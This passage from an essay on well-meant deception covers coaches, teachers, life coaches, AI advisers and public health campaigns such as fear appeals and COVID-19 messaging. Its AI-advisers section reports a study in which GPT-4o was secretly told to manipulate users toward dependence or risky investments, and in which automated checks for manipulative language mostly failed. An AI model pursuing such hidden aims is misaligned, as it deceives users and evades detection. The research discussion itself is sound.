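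People often ride faster when they have anyone to chase, so this experiment can't show that the lie helped. Testing that requires a comparison group that faces the same opponent but knows the truth about it. Jones, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained*, had 17 trained men race an opponent that was 2% faster than their own best ride. Eight believed it was an exact replay of that ride, and nine knew it was faster. Over 16.1 kilometres, the deceived riders improved by 18 seconds and the informed riders by 16, a difference that could easily be chance.

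In *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained*, a reply to the paper of the same title, Shei, Adamic and colleagues (2017) object that this opponent was too fast for a fair test, because riding 2% faster takes nearly 6% more power. They also cite a 2012 experiment in which cyclists improved by 1.7% when deceived and by only 1.0% against an honest replay. But the honest replay was slower than the deceptive opponent, so the deceived riders may have gone faster just because they had a faster opponent to chase.

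The best evidence for deception comes from Paul Ansdell and colleagues (2018), whose cyclists rode 4 kilometres in 361 seconds instead of 367 when deceived about an opponent's speed, but lost the whole gain once they knew the truth. Matta, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, cardioventilatory and perceptual responses to perceived opponent ability*, found no such advantage from deception. Their 12 trained men averaged 276 watts over 20 minutes alone, 284 watts against an opponent they knew to be 2% stronger than they had been in earlier races, and 280 watts when they believed the same opponent was another cyclist who might have taken a performance-enhancing drink.

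| Experiment | Gain over riding alone when deceived | Gain when told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues | 1.0% less time | Not tested |
| Jones and colleagues | 1.1% less time | 1.0% less time |
| Shei and colleagues | 2.1% less time | 2.1% less time, on a later ride |
| Ansdell and colleagues | 1.6% less time | None |
| Matta and colleagues | 1.4% more power (could be chance) | 2.9% more power |

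The evidence is weak in both directions because the samples are tiny and Matta's two sets of instructions differed in more than honesty. The informed riders were told that keeping up would improve their performance, while the deceived riders were trying to win. Still, one experiment supports the belief that a coach needs to lie about the opponent, and three suggest otherwise.

The experiments also give some idea of what happens when athletes find out. Jones and colleagues told the deceived riders the truth just before a last ride alone, expecting that knowing how well they had done would help them. Instead, both groups fell back to their original times. Shei and colleagues also told their riders the truth, but left the faster opponent on the screen, and the gain lasted. The most likely explanation is that the opponent matters more than what riders believe about it. If so, Marco can put a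 faster opponent on Leila's screen and tell her how fast it is.

Another reason for Marco to be honest is that Leila will have to judge her own pace on race day, and false readings in training would teach her to judge it wrongly. If she finds out about them, she may also stop believing him. That matters more here than in a laboratory study, where the volunteer can go home afterwards, because Leila needs to believe Marco next month when he tells her to rest her knee.

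### Whether hiring a coach is consent

Marco could reply that Leila agreed to this sort of thing when she hired him. She certainly agreed to some unpleasant influence. Coaches shout, set sessions their athletes hate, and refuse to say how many sprints are left so that nobody saves energy for the last one. An athlete who knows coaches do this has little to complain about, like a footballer who falls for a feint.

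It is less clear that the athlete agreed to be lied to. The question comes up most often with placebos, because athletes perform better after taking something they wrongly believe will help. Raglin and Szabo report that nearly half of athletes say they have benefited from a placebo, and that a similar proportion of coaches say they give them. In *Elite athletes' attitudes towards the use of placebo-induced performance enhancement in sports*, a survey of 79 elite athletes, 67% said they wouldn't mind being deceived with a placebo if it worked, and 53% said they would take an unknown but legitimate substance from their coach.

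So most of these athletes might well have agreed, but about a third did not say they would. Marco can't tell which sort of athlete Leila is from the fact that she hired him. He can easily find out by asking her in general terms at the start of the season, and he could still surprise her later. Athletes who would swallow an unknown substance are also taking a bigger risk than they may realise, because anti-doping rules hold them responsible for any banned drug in their bodies, whoever gave it to them.

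Chhabra and Szabo (2024), in *Placebo and Nocebo Effects on Sports and Exercise Performance*, agree that coaches need the athlete's consent for hidden placebos, and warn that an athlete who discovers the deception may lose trust in the coach. They reviewed 20 recent studies with 535 participants and found an average placebo benefit of 0.67 standard deviations. The benefit was only 0.16 when participants knew they were taking a placebo, but that figure is weak evidence of how much deception adds because it comes from a single study of 28 female cyclists, who rode 0.7% faster.

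In one study in their review, twelve young elite kayakers ate a mint after their coach, helped by an actor playing a role model, convinced them that it contained a performance-enhancing ingredient. They went 3.65% further in a two-minute sprint. Chhabra and Szabo suggest that such tricks may work well on children because children trust adults, but that trust is also the best reason not to use them. The deception may also be unnecessary. *Placebo Effects on the Enjoyment of Physical Activity and Performance*, a trial with 101 kindergarten children, found that a placebo helped them sprint faster, and helped just as much when the adults told them it was a placebo.

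### Overpraise

Teachers have less of a mandate than coaches, because children don't hire them and seldom choose what to study, though most pupils do want to pass. A teacher may think that a discouraged girl will work harder at mathematics if he tells her she has a gift for it. If he tells her this knowing it is false, he is deceiving her into persisting for her own good.

When a teacher gives a pupil an insincere compliment about her ability, she may believe it for longer than he intended. Pupils use what teachers tell them about their ability to decide which courses to take and whether to ask for help. If she chooses advanced mathematics because of the compliment, she may spend two years finding out that he didn't mean it.

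Overpraise can also discourage the children it is meant to help. In 2014 Eddie Brummelman and colleagues asked 240 children at a Dutch science museum to copy a Van Gogh painting. Each child then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing beautiful, called it incredibly beautiful, or gave no praise. Next, the children chose between copying easy pictures and copying hard ones from which they would learn more. Children with low self-esteem were less willing to try the hard pictures after inflated praise than after modest praise. Inflated praise had the opposite effect on children with high self-esteem. The researchers suspected that inflated praise sets a standard that insecure children fear they won't meet.

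In the same set of studies, adults gave more inflated praise to children they believed had low self-esteem. They meant to be kind, but these were the wrong children to praise this way. A single word said in a museum doesn't show what years of flattery would do. But a teacher who relies on flattery should at least notice that the pupils who seem to need it most may react worst to it.

A teacher could tell a student something encouraging that is also true. In 2014 David Yeager and colleagues had teachers write critical comments on essays by 44 American twelve- and thirteen-year-olds. Half of the students also got a note saying that the teacher had given the comments because he or she had high expectations and knew the student could meet them. Among the Black students, about 70% of those who got this note revised their essays, compared with 17% of those who got a neutral one. The sample was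 very small, so the true effect is probably smaller. The encouragement was also less honest than it looks, because the teachers wrote the notes in advance and the researchers handed them out at random, so a teacher may not have had that confidence in a particular student. A teacher can avoid that problem by writing such a note only when he or she means it.

### Exercises with an unannounced purpose

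Psychologists have designed brief classroom exercises to change how students think about setbacks, and they usually don't announce the purpose. A common one teaches that people can develop their intellectual abilities, an idea known as a growth mindset. Students read about how the brain changes with learning, then write advice for future students who are struggling. The designers hope that students will come to believe the idea by explaining it to others. They also worry that students who know they are being helped will conclude that someone thinks they need it.

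In 2019, Yeager and colleagues reported the largest test. About 12,000 students aged 14 and 15 in 65 American schools spent less than an hour online on either this exercise or a lesson about the brain that left out the message about ability. The exercise raised the average grade of lower-achieving students by 0.1 points on a scale of roughly 0 to 4. The gain is small, but the exercise costs very little.

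Other results are less encouraging. A 2019 trial with about 5,000 pupils in 101 English primary schools found that a longer programme taught by teachers made no difference to the pupils' progress, though some of the comparison schools were already teaching similar ideas. In 2023 Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne pooled 63 studies of growth-mindset programmes and found an average benefit of 0.05 standard deviations, and a smaller one in the best-designed studies.

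In a related exercise, new university students are told that most people worry about fitting in and that the worry usually passes. In 2023 Gregory Walton and colleagues reported that, among nearly 27,000 students at 22 American colleges, the exercise helped more students complete their first year full-time. It helped mainly in groups that had often done badly and at colleges where members of those groups did come to feel at home. At the other colleges the reassurance was less accurate, and it helped less.

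These exercises could be called manipulative, because their designers choose what students read in order to change their beliefs, and hide the reason. But what students read is at least supposed to be true, and they can disagree with it. The request for advice is more doubtful. It is a lie unless someone passes the letters on to younger students, and even then it has a second purpose.

Whether the secrecy is necessary depends on the exercise. In values affirmation, students write for a few minutes about something that matters to them, such as family or music, which is meant to make them feel less threatened by criticism or failure. David Sherman and colleagues found in 2009 that the effect weakened when they told people that the exercise was designed to boost self-esteem. But in 2013 Arielle Silverman and colleagues found that people who knew about the benefits could still gain from the exercise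 if they could choose whether to do it. So pressure, rather than openness, may spoil the effect, in which case the remedy is to offer the exercise instead of imposing it.

Nobody seems to have run a large trial comparing announced and unannounced versions of the growth-mindset exercise. Until someone does, schools can't claim that secrecy is essential. They could tell the whole year group that the school sometimes tries out short activities to help people learn, and explain each one afterwards. No student would feel singled out, and any who objected could say so.

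### Coaching clients towards their own goals

Professional coaches help clients with work and personal decisions, and often describe their job as helping people reach their own goals. The International Coaching Federation, the largest professional body, builds this into its rules. Its code of ethics requires coaches to agree in advance on everyone's roles and responsibilities, including those of an employer who is paying, and to respect the client's right to end the coaching. Its core competencies include establishing with the client what the client wants to accomplish, and sharing observations "without attachment", meaning without needing the client to accept them.

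The code requires coaches to make true statements about their services and qualifications, but it has no detailed rule about honesty in the coaching itself that would cover, for example, a coach who invents an inspiring former client. Doing this would break the spirit of the code, which names integrity among its values, but the coach would have to work that out himself.

If manipulators set up unfair terms of social exchange, as Patricia Greenspan suggests, the same words can be acceptable from one person and manipulative from another. Leila can object if her coach, Marco, misleads her about her times, because she pays him to help her understand them. She has no such complaint against a rival who bluffs about how fresh his legs feel, because rivals don't owe each other that information.

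A coach may have his own goal for a client. Priya, for example, hires Daniel because she wants a promotion and needs to get better at running meetings. After three sessions, he decides she would be happier if she left the company. He doesn't tell her this. Each week he asks what drained her, and he follows up every complaint but none of the good news. He tells her about real clients who left their jobs and flourished but doesn't mention those who regretted it, and by the summer she has resigned.

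Everything Daniel told Priya was true, and she may well be happier. On Greenspan's account, he still manipulated her unfairly. She told him about her bad days so that he could help her get promoted, and he used what she said for something else. She also had less reason to be on her guard than with a headhunter, who would have said much the same things but whose purpose she would have known.

Daniel's method resembles motivational interviewing, except that he hides a goal Priya doesn't share. If he had told her that she seemed unhappy in her job and asked whether she wanted to spend a session on whether to stay, she could have said no or changed the goal. He would have given up his secret influence, but his observation would have been nearly as useful.

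Greenspan's idea has limits, because terms can be unfair even when everyone has accepted them. If Daniel's contract said in small print that he might pursue whatever outcome he judged best, Priya's signature would hardly make that term fair. An employer that pays for the coaching can also set its own terms, such as telling Daniel to keep Priya from leaving. If she doesn't know this, she is in a worse position than before, even though he is doing what he agreed to do. So the terms must be ones the client understands and could reasonably accept.

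A trick also isn't fair just because it is common. If coaches usually lied about lap times, athletes who knew this would have less reason to complain, but they would also stop believing their lap times. And many athletes don't know which tricks are common. Nearly half of coaches say they give placebos, but that doesn't make it fair to give one to an athlete who has never heard of the practice.

An agreed goal doesn't make every method acceptable either. Marco would wrong Leila if he told her that her mother was too ill to watch the race, hoping that anger or grief would make her faster. But Leila chose her goal herself, a choice that Daniel made for Priya. If Marco is wrong about how to get Leila under the hour, they will both find out from her race time. Nothing that happens after Priya resigns will clearly show whether Daniel was wrong about the life she wants, since she might have come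 to like the promotion just as much. This is why steering people towards their own goals, in a role they have agreed to, is easier to defend than choosing the goals for them.

### AI systems as advisers

Many people now take decisions like Priya's to a chatbot. Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that such systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone with intentions and understanding, even when people know it doesn't. This helps to explain why people use chatbots as advisers and companions. The terms of that relationship are far from settled, and a user may think of the system as a friend while the company that runs it thinks of the user as a customer.

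Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied what happens when such an adviser has an undisclosed aim. Their 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The researchers secretly instructed the model to serve somebody else's interests with some participants, for example by making them more dependent on it or encouraging risky investments, and to promote the user's well-being with others. For the rest, the model had no hidden aim.

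Advisers with harmful hidden aims moved people's beliefs by about 10 points on average, while those with benevolent aims moved them by about zero. The near-zero average doesn't show that secret benevolence has no effect and is therefore harmless, because opposite changes in belief could cancel out. The researchers had written the statements around the hidden incentives, and many expressed what a harmful adviser would want people to think, such as that overworking can improve life outcomes. A well-meaning adviser might make one person agree more with such a statement and another agree less. The study also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether anyone acted on the advice or was better off for it.

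It does show why users have reason to object to hidden aims of both kinds. A person talking to the model couldn't easily have told which instruction it had received. Experts reading the conversation might not do much better, because most of the automated tests for manipulative language that Shen and colleagues tried had almost no relation to how much people's beliefs changed. If users accepted secret steering whenever it was benevolent, they would have no way to check that it was. Shen and colleagues point out that steering someone away from a considered choice can be good for society and still paternalistic towards that person.

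A harder question is what an assistant should do when users ask for something that seems bad for them. In 2025 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked whether AI companions should serve what people want now or what will be good for them later, and noted that either policy can go wrong. *Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, several of whom work at leading AI companies, calls for AI systems that help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. It acknowledges that this could become paternalistic, especially if a system steers people by values it doesn't disclose. It responds by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines the goals. People who prefer an assistant that simply follows instructions should be able to choose one.

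That is much the same as the distinction between Marco and Daniel, and it works best when users have stated their deeper goals, which most haven't. An assistant that infers those goals from someone's late-night conversations may be as wrong about that person as relatives often are about each other. A widely used assistant with a mistaken idea of the good life could also push millions of people in the same direction, whereas a friend with the same idea can mislead only a few.

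But a coach can resist a request without manipulation. Suppose Leila replaces Marco with an AI coach and tells it to hold her to her training plan. One wet evening she says she wants to skip her ride. The system can remind her what she asked for and argue with her, because she gave it that job. It shouldn't tell her that the rain is about to stop when the forecast is for more rain. If it calculates that she trains too much and would be happier seeing her friends, it can tell her so. It shouldn't quietly shorten her rides while she believes she is preparing to break the hour.

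## Public health messages

A health ministry can't ask each of the millions of people who will see its posters what they want, the way Leila's AI coach can ask her. Suppose a ministry hears that the doctor's threat of blindness got her patient to exercise, and prints the same threat on posters. The posters will also reach people who already exercise, people too ill to start, and a man with glaucoma who now thinks he brought it on himself. Ruth could tell Sam which tricks he might use on her, but the people who see the posters haven't agreed to be manipulated.

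Even a campaign that says nothing false can push people toward a choice that suits only some of them. Breast cancer screening saves some lives, but it also finds cancers that would never have caused harm, and women are treated for them anyway. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, point out that for some women it isn't clear whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. Information meant to help a woman decide would therefore look quite different from a campaign to raise attendance.

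A public deception can also make later messages less effective. Suppose an exaggerated warning about flu gets 30,000 extra people vaccinated this winter, but if a newspaper exposes the exaggeration, 50,000 fewer people will get vaccinated in each of the next two winters. On these invented figures, the exaggeration can be expected to do more harm than good if the chance of exposure is above 30%. Irving may be able to keep his story about the gun secret for life, but journalists check what ministries say, and courts can order ministries to release their emails.

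### Protecting the audience and protecting others

A health message is paternalistic when it aims to help the people who receive it, but not when it aims to help the people around them. An advertisement urging a man to drink less for the sake of his liver is meant for his own good, while one urging him not to drive home drunk is mainly meant to protect other people, so he can't object that his driving is nobody else's business. Oxman and colleagues accordingly think that persuasion is easier to justify the more a behavior affects others.

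But this answers only one of the two objections to benevolent manipulation. If the advertisement uses an invented figure for how many drunk drivers the police catch, the driver can still object to being deceived, even if few people will sympathise.

Vaccination often aims to protect both the person vaccinated and other people, so an agency may be tempted to appeal to one aim while pursuing the other. Suppose a disease is dangerous to the old and mild in the young. An agency could tell a healthy 20-year-old man that getting vaccinated will help protect his grandmother. If it doubts that he will act for her sake, it might exaggerate the danger to him instead. He would then think the agency was trying to protect him when it was using him to protect somebody else. That might be justified if enough lives depended on it, but the agency couldn't defend it as being for his own good.

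A message that steers parents towards having their child vaccinated is for the child's good, so it isn't paternalistic towards the parents in Dworkin's sense. The parents can still object if it misleads them.

### Fear and disgust

Many health campaigns try to frighten people, and at least one expert on the method calls it manipulation. Kim Witte, in *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research*, writes of her profession that "our ultimate goal is to manipulate people into practicing healthy behaviors".

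A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to people who don't do what it recommends. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of experiments on about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations more than a milder message or none did. That puts the average person who saw the frightening message ahead of about 61% of those who didn't. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the effect small in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), but also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". That seems high, since an effect of 0.29 usually means an increase of about 70% in the odds.

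Fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccine, and when they explained how to avoid the danger. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) had found that strong fear changed behavior most when people thought they could do something about the threat. When people thought they couldn't, strong fear mostly made them avoid the message or resent it.

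Researchers still disagree about how often fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some think they work only in very rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that fear appeals leave people worse off than a comparison group, but the appeals sometimes backfire in individual experiments. In one by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children increased the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The Scared Straight programmes did more harm, though they used visits to prison inmates rather than advertisements.

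Frightening people is also much easier than changing what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 participants. Threatening messages about road accidents had a large effect on fear (a correlation of 0.64) but no significant effect on driving in the laboratory. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study counted vaccinations, and in that study a flipchart about tetanus led to about as many vaccinations without the frightening material as with it.

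The best evidence on disgust comes from cigarette packets. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (2015), Noar, Hall and colleagues combined 37 studies with 33,613 participants and found that pictures did better than text on most measures, including people's intentions to quit. In 2016, Noel Brewer and colleagues put warnings on the packets of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Of the smokers given pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those given only text. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking.

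Other trials have had mixed results on whether pictures change behavior. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, gave packs with graphic warnings to daily smokers who weren't ready to quit. After three months, these smokers thought more about quitting than those without the graphic packs, but they smoked as much and were no more likely to have stopped. Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, found that adults who saw pictures on little cigars reported more quitting behaviors than those who saw the usual text. That trial had 1,029 participants, but they reported their own behavior, and its three weeks are a short time to judge whether someone has quit.

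So the benefit is probably real but small. A small effect can still matter when it costs almost nothing. If an extra 2 in every 100 smokers stopped for good, a country with ten million smokers would have 200,000 fewer. But each smoker benefits little from a picture that makes quitting 2 percentage points more likely. This is a weaker excuse for manipulation than Irving's, because he expected to make a large difference to one woman.

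### When fear exceeds the danger

The philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby points out that a vivid image can convey a real danger better than a number does. A smoker can know the death rate and feel nothing. If a picture of a diseased lung makes the risk feel as bad as it is, he understands his situation better, and by Noggle's standard nobody has manipulated him.

Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015), in *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, found that graphic labels made smokers think as well as feel. But *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* reports that when Brewer and colleagues looked at why their warnings had worked, they found that the pictures had changed almost none of the smokers' beliefs or attitudes. The pictures got more attention and started more conversations. They seem to have worked more by reminding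 smokers of what they already believed than by teaching them anything. A reminder needn't be manipulative if what it brings to mind is true and important, though smokers can't opt out of this one.

In *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, Brown (2024) accepts that emotion sometimes makes beliefs more accurate, but she doubts that an agency can adjust a message so that people generally end up with the right amount of fear. One imaginary campaign asks smokers to picture their families watching them struggle to breathe. It also lists what the health service could buy with the money it spends on treating smokers, such as better school meals. The first appeal may give a careless smoker the fear he lacks. The second may make him believe, though nobody has promised it, that the money will go to schools if he quits.

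An agency could test whether a message frightens people too much by showing it to a sample of people and asking them to rank the danger against others they know. This is better than telling them the true risk and seeing whether their fear falls, because figures may reduce appropriate fear too, which is why Blumenthal-Barby defends pictures. Smoking kills at least half of those who never stop, so someone who sees a cigarette packet and then fears smoking more than driving has ranked the two correctly. If a poster about wine left people more afraid of one glass a week than of a packet of cigarettes a day, it would have frightened them too much, even if every word on it was true.

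The agency would have to consider the whole range of responses to a picture, whereas Irving had to consider only Tonya's. A picture that raises a complacent man's fear to the right level may terrify a woman who was already anxious.

Some campaigns that would fail this test could still be defensible. LSE's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* discusses advertising that played on men's fear of impotence, implying that it was a likely result of smoking and showing remarkably young victims. The argument is that manipulation isn't so bad when it counters other manipulation, and tobacco companies had spent decades making cigarettes look sexy. This resembles the case in which Irving's lie about the gun cancels Tonya's mistake about her ex-partner. It has the same weakness, because it works only for people whose mistake is about as large as the correction. A boy who never thought smoking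 was sexy has no such mistake to correct, so he just learns something false about impotence.

### People who already have the disease

A campaign that makes a disease look horrifying can also stigmatize the people who have it. In 2010 New York City's health department ran an advertisement warning that HIV can lead to dementia, brittle bones and anal cancer. Some groups that worked with gay men and people with HIV asked the city to withdraw it, partly because of how it portrayed people with the virus. Oxman and colleagues report that scare tactics about HIV and AIDS contributed to stigma, and that well-meant campaigns against obesity may have led people to blame and shame fat people.

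A man who already has HIV can't avoid infection by watching the advertisement. He gets the threat without the remedy, which is when Witte and Allen found that fear does least good. If other people become afraid of him, he may lose friends or put off seeing a doctor. His complaint is that the city burdened him to protect others without asking him. This isn't an objection to paternalism, because nobody frightened him for his own good. The city would owe him a justification even if the campaign prevented many infections.

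Campaigners can reduce this harm by presenting the behavior as frightening, rather than the people who have the disease, and by showing treatment as well as the damage the disease does. They can also ask people with the disease to review the advertisement before it runs. Some may approve of it, since they know firsthand what it is meant to prevent.

### Slanted figures

Most health messages are less dramatic than this and look like plain information. Brown thinks this appearance is the problem with many of them. She calls a message sneakily persuasive if it appears to give a balanced account of the evidence but selects the evidence to get people to do something.

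One common method is to give the benefits of a treatment as a relative risk and the harms as an absolute one. In Brown's example, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The benefit sounds 250 times as large as the harm. But if a patient's starting risk of a heart attack was 0.4%, the drug lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is equal to the added risk of liver injury. He might still want the drug, because a heart attack is usually worse, but he would have to weigh the two risks.

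Health authorities can sometimes make claims about drugs that companies can't. According to Oxman and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration made the producers of the flu drugs Relenza and Tamiflu state on the label that nobody had proved the drugs reduce complications. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), another federal agency, could still tell the public that the drugs reduced complications and saved lives.

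### The advice on masks

The best-known accusations of well-meant deception come from the COVID-19 pandemic. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in keeping the public from catching the virus, and that everyone would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's leading expert on infectious diseases, said on *60 Minutes* that there was no reason to walk around with a mask. He said a mask might block a droplet but didn't protect people as well as they thought, and that buying masks could cause a shortage. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public.

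In June Fauci told the financial news site *TheStreet* that experts had been worried because masks were in very short supply and health workers needed them. Many people took this as an admission that he had lied. He has also given other reasons for the change, saying that in early March officials didn't know how often people without symptoms spread the virus, and had little evidence that masks worked outside hospitals. The CDC also cited spread by people without symptoms when it changed its advice.

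A private email supports Fauci's account. On 5 February he replied to Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, who had asked whether to take a mask on a trip. He told her that a typical drugstore mask was "not really effective" in keeping out the virus and advised her not to wear one. He had no reason to mislead her to save one mask, so he probably believed what he later said on television.

That suggests Adams wasn't lying, but his advice may still have been slanted. He said that masks are not effective, which is a stronger claim than saying there is little evidence that they protect the wearer. The shortage may have made the stronger wording more attractive. Later in the pandemic, officials slanted their messages the other way. Oxman and colleagues give "masks save lives" as an example of a slogan meant to get people to wear masks rather than to help them understand why they should.

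If the early advice was manipulation, it was meant to protect nurses, and anyone who bought no mask because of it gave up whatever protection a mask would have offered. The usual defence of benevolent manipulation, that it leaves the target better off, therefore doesn't apply. To justify it, the officials would need to show that the nurses' need was great enough and that an honest appeal would have failed. They could have said that nobody knew whether masks helped in the street, but that nurses certainly needed them. Adams made the second point in the same message. Some people would have bought masks anyway, but nobody knows how many.

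### The herd-immunity figures

The herd-immunity threshold is the share of a population that has to be immune before an infection can't keep spreading. In the simplest model, if each infected person would infect *R* others when nobody is immune, the threshold is 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is 3, it is 67%, and if *R* is 4, it is 75%. If a vaccine blocks only some infections, the share who need to be vaccinated is higher than the threshold. With an *R* of 3 and a vaccine that blocks 80% of infections, it is 67% divided by 0.8, or about 83%. In 2020 nobody knew with much confidence what *R* was for COVID-19 or what share of infections a vaccine would block, so an honest expert could easily have changed his estimate.

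Fauci's estimate of the herd immunity threshold for Covid-19 rose during 2020 from 60–70% to as much as 85%. In December he told Donald McNeil of the *New York Times* that new science was only part of the reason. When polls suggested that about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he had said 70 to 75%. When newer polls put that share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and went to 80 or 85%. He believed the true figure was between 70 and 90%, but he didn't want to say 90% because it might discourage people. A few days later he told CNN that his figures were guesses and he had been giving a range.

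Every figure Fauci gave for the herd immunity threshold in the later months of 2020 was one he thought might be right. The problem is that he chose among them partly by what he thought the public was ready to hear. A surgeon may mention the survival rate because patients misread it least, but not because it gets her the consent she wants. Fauci could have said just as briefly that the threshold was somewhere between 70 and 90% and not yet known.

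He may have been right that a figure of 90% would have made people give up, though he doesn't seem to have had evidence for it. But *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, on an earlier outbreak, suggests that being open about aims such as herd immunity may lead the public to accept them. The figure also mattered less to each listener than the dispute implied, since someone deciding whether the vaccine is good for her learns little from the percentage of other people who need it.

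### The effects of candour

Officials who are not fully honest with the public usually fear that people will react badly to doubts and drawbacks. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Some participants read vague, reassuring statements about a vaccine, while others read specific facts, either favorable or unfavorable.

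Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated, so the officials' fear has some basis, but openness also increased trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen says that hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so authorities can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having. It is harder to answer people who hesitate because they think officials are hiding something.

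In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared whole messages, some persuasive and some balanced. In April 2021, 977 unvaccinated British adults read a text adapted from the National Health Service's website, which encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines safe and effective. Another 982 read a balanced version that gave the results of a typical trial, how often side effects occurred, and what was still unknown, such as how long protection would last. In a second experiment, people read a persuasive or a balanced text about building a nuclear power station.

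| Topic and measure | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: trust in the information, from 1 to 7 | 5.28 | 5.39 (could be chance) |
| Vaccines: intention to be vaccinated | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Nuclear power: trust in the information, from 1 to 7 | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power: support for the power station | Higher | Lower |

These averages combine readers who responded differently. In both experiments, people who started out sceptical trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one. Only the most enthusiastic 14% of readers trusted the persuasive vaccine text slightly more. So one-sided messages lose the most trust among the people a campaign most needs to reach. But the persuasive text about the power station won more support for it, even though people trusted the text less, which suggests that honesty is not always the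 more effective tactic.

Candour also gives people's confidence some protection against later bad news. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,165 people read about an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine. Those given a range for its safety and effectiveness were no less willing to take it than those given a single figure. When the results turned out worse than expected but still within the range, those who had seen the range lost less confidence.

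The way speakers express doubt seems to affect how much people trust them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran experiments, including one on the BBC News website, and found that giving a numerical range had only a minor effect on trust. Admitting that the evidence itself is poor seems to reduce trust more. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information*, people who read that the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19 was of low quality trusted the claim less, and were less inclined to wear it, than people who read that the evidence was of high quality. People should respond to weak evidence this way, and an agency that calls it a failure of communication wants more trust than its evidence justifies.

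Outside experiments, people do complain about a lack of openness. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic on vaccine-hesitant people* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt that important information was missing, but more of them, about 91%, blamed communication they couldn't understand. Hesitant people may be blaming officials for doubts they already had. Respondents found a sample message that gave benefits and harms in absolute numbers no more trustworthy than one that gave only a relative benefit.

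A speaker can also mislead by expressing too much doubt. In 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, although a large body of research has found none. Robert Böhm and colleagues tested the new wording in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, they surveyed 2,989 American adults, some of whom read the old text, some the new text and some neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less inclined to get them, and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar across political parties. The new wording suggests much more doubt than the evidence supports, even though it sounds modest and studies never completely rule anything out. This makes it as slanted as "masks are not effective" was. LISAvienna reports that the researchers want agencies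 to document significant changes to their messages and, where possible, test beforehand how the public understands them.

### Leaflets and chatbots

Until recently, a health agency had to give everyone the same message. A chatbot can address each person's worries, which might solve the problem that people's interests differ. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about vaccinating their child against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and some other cancers.

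Some parents got no message, while others spent at least three minutes reading government health material or talking to one of two chatbots instructed to persuade them. One chatbot wrote in its default style, with long answers and bullet points, and the other was brief and chatty. A clinician checked 50 of the chatbots' most evidence-based answers and found them all accurate. The table shows how much higher each group's intention to vaccinate was, on a 100-point scale, than that of the parents who got no message.

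| What parents received | Straight away | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | About 12 points | 7.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Default chatbot | 10.3 points | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Chatty chatbot | 7.1 points | No significant gain | No significant gain |

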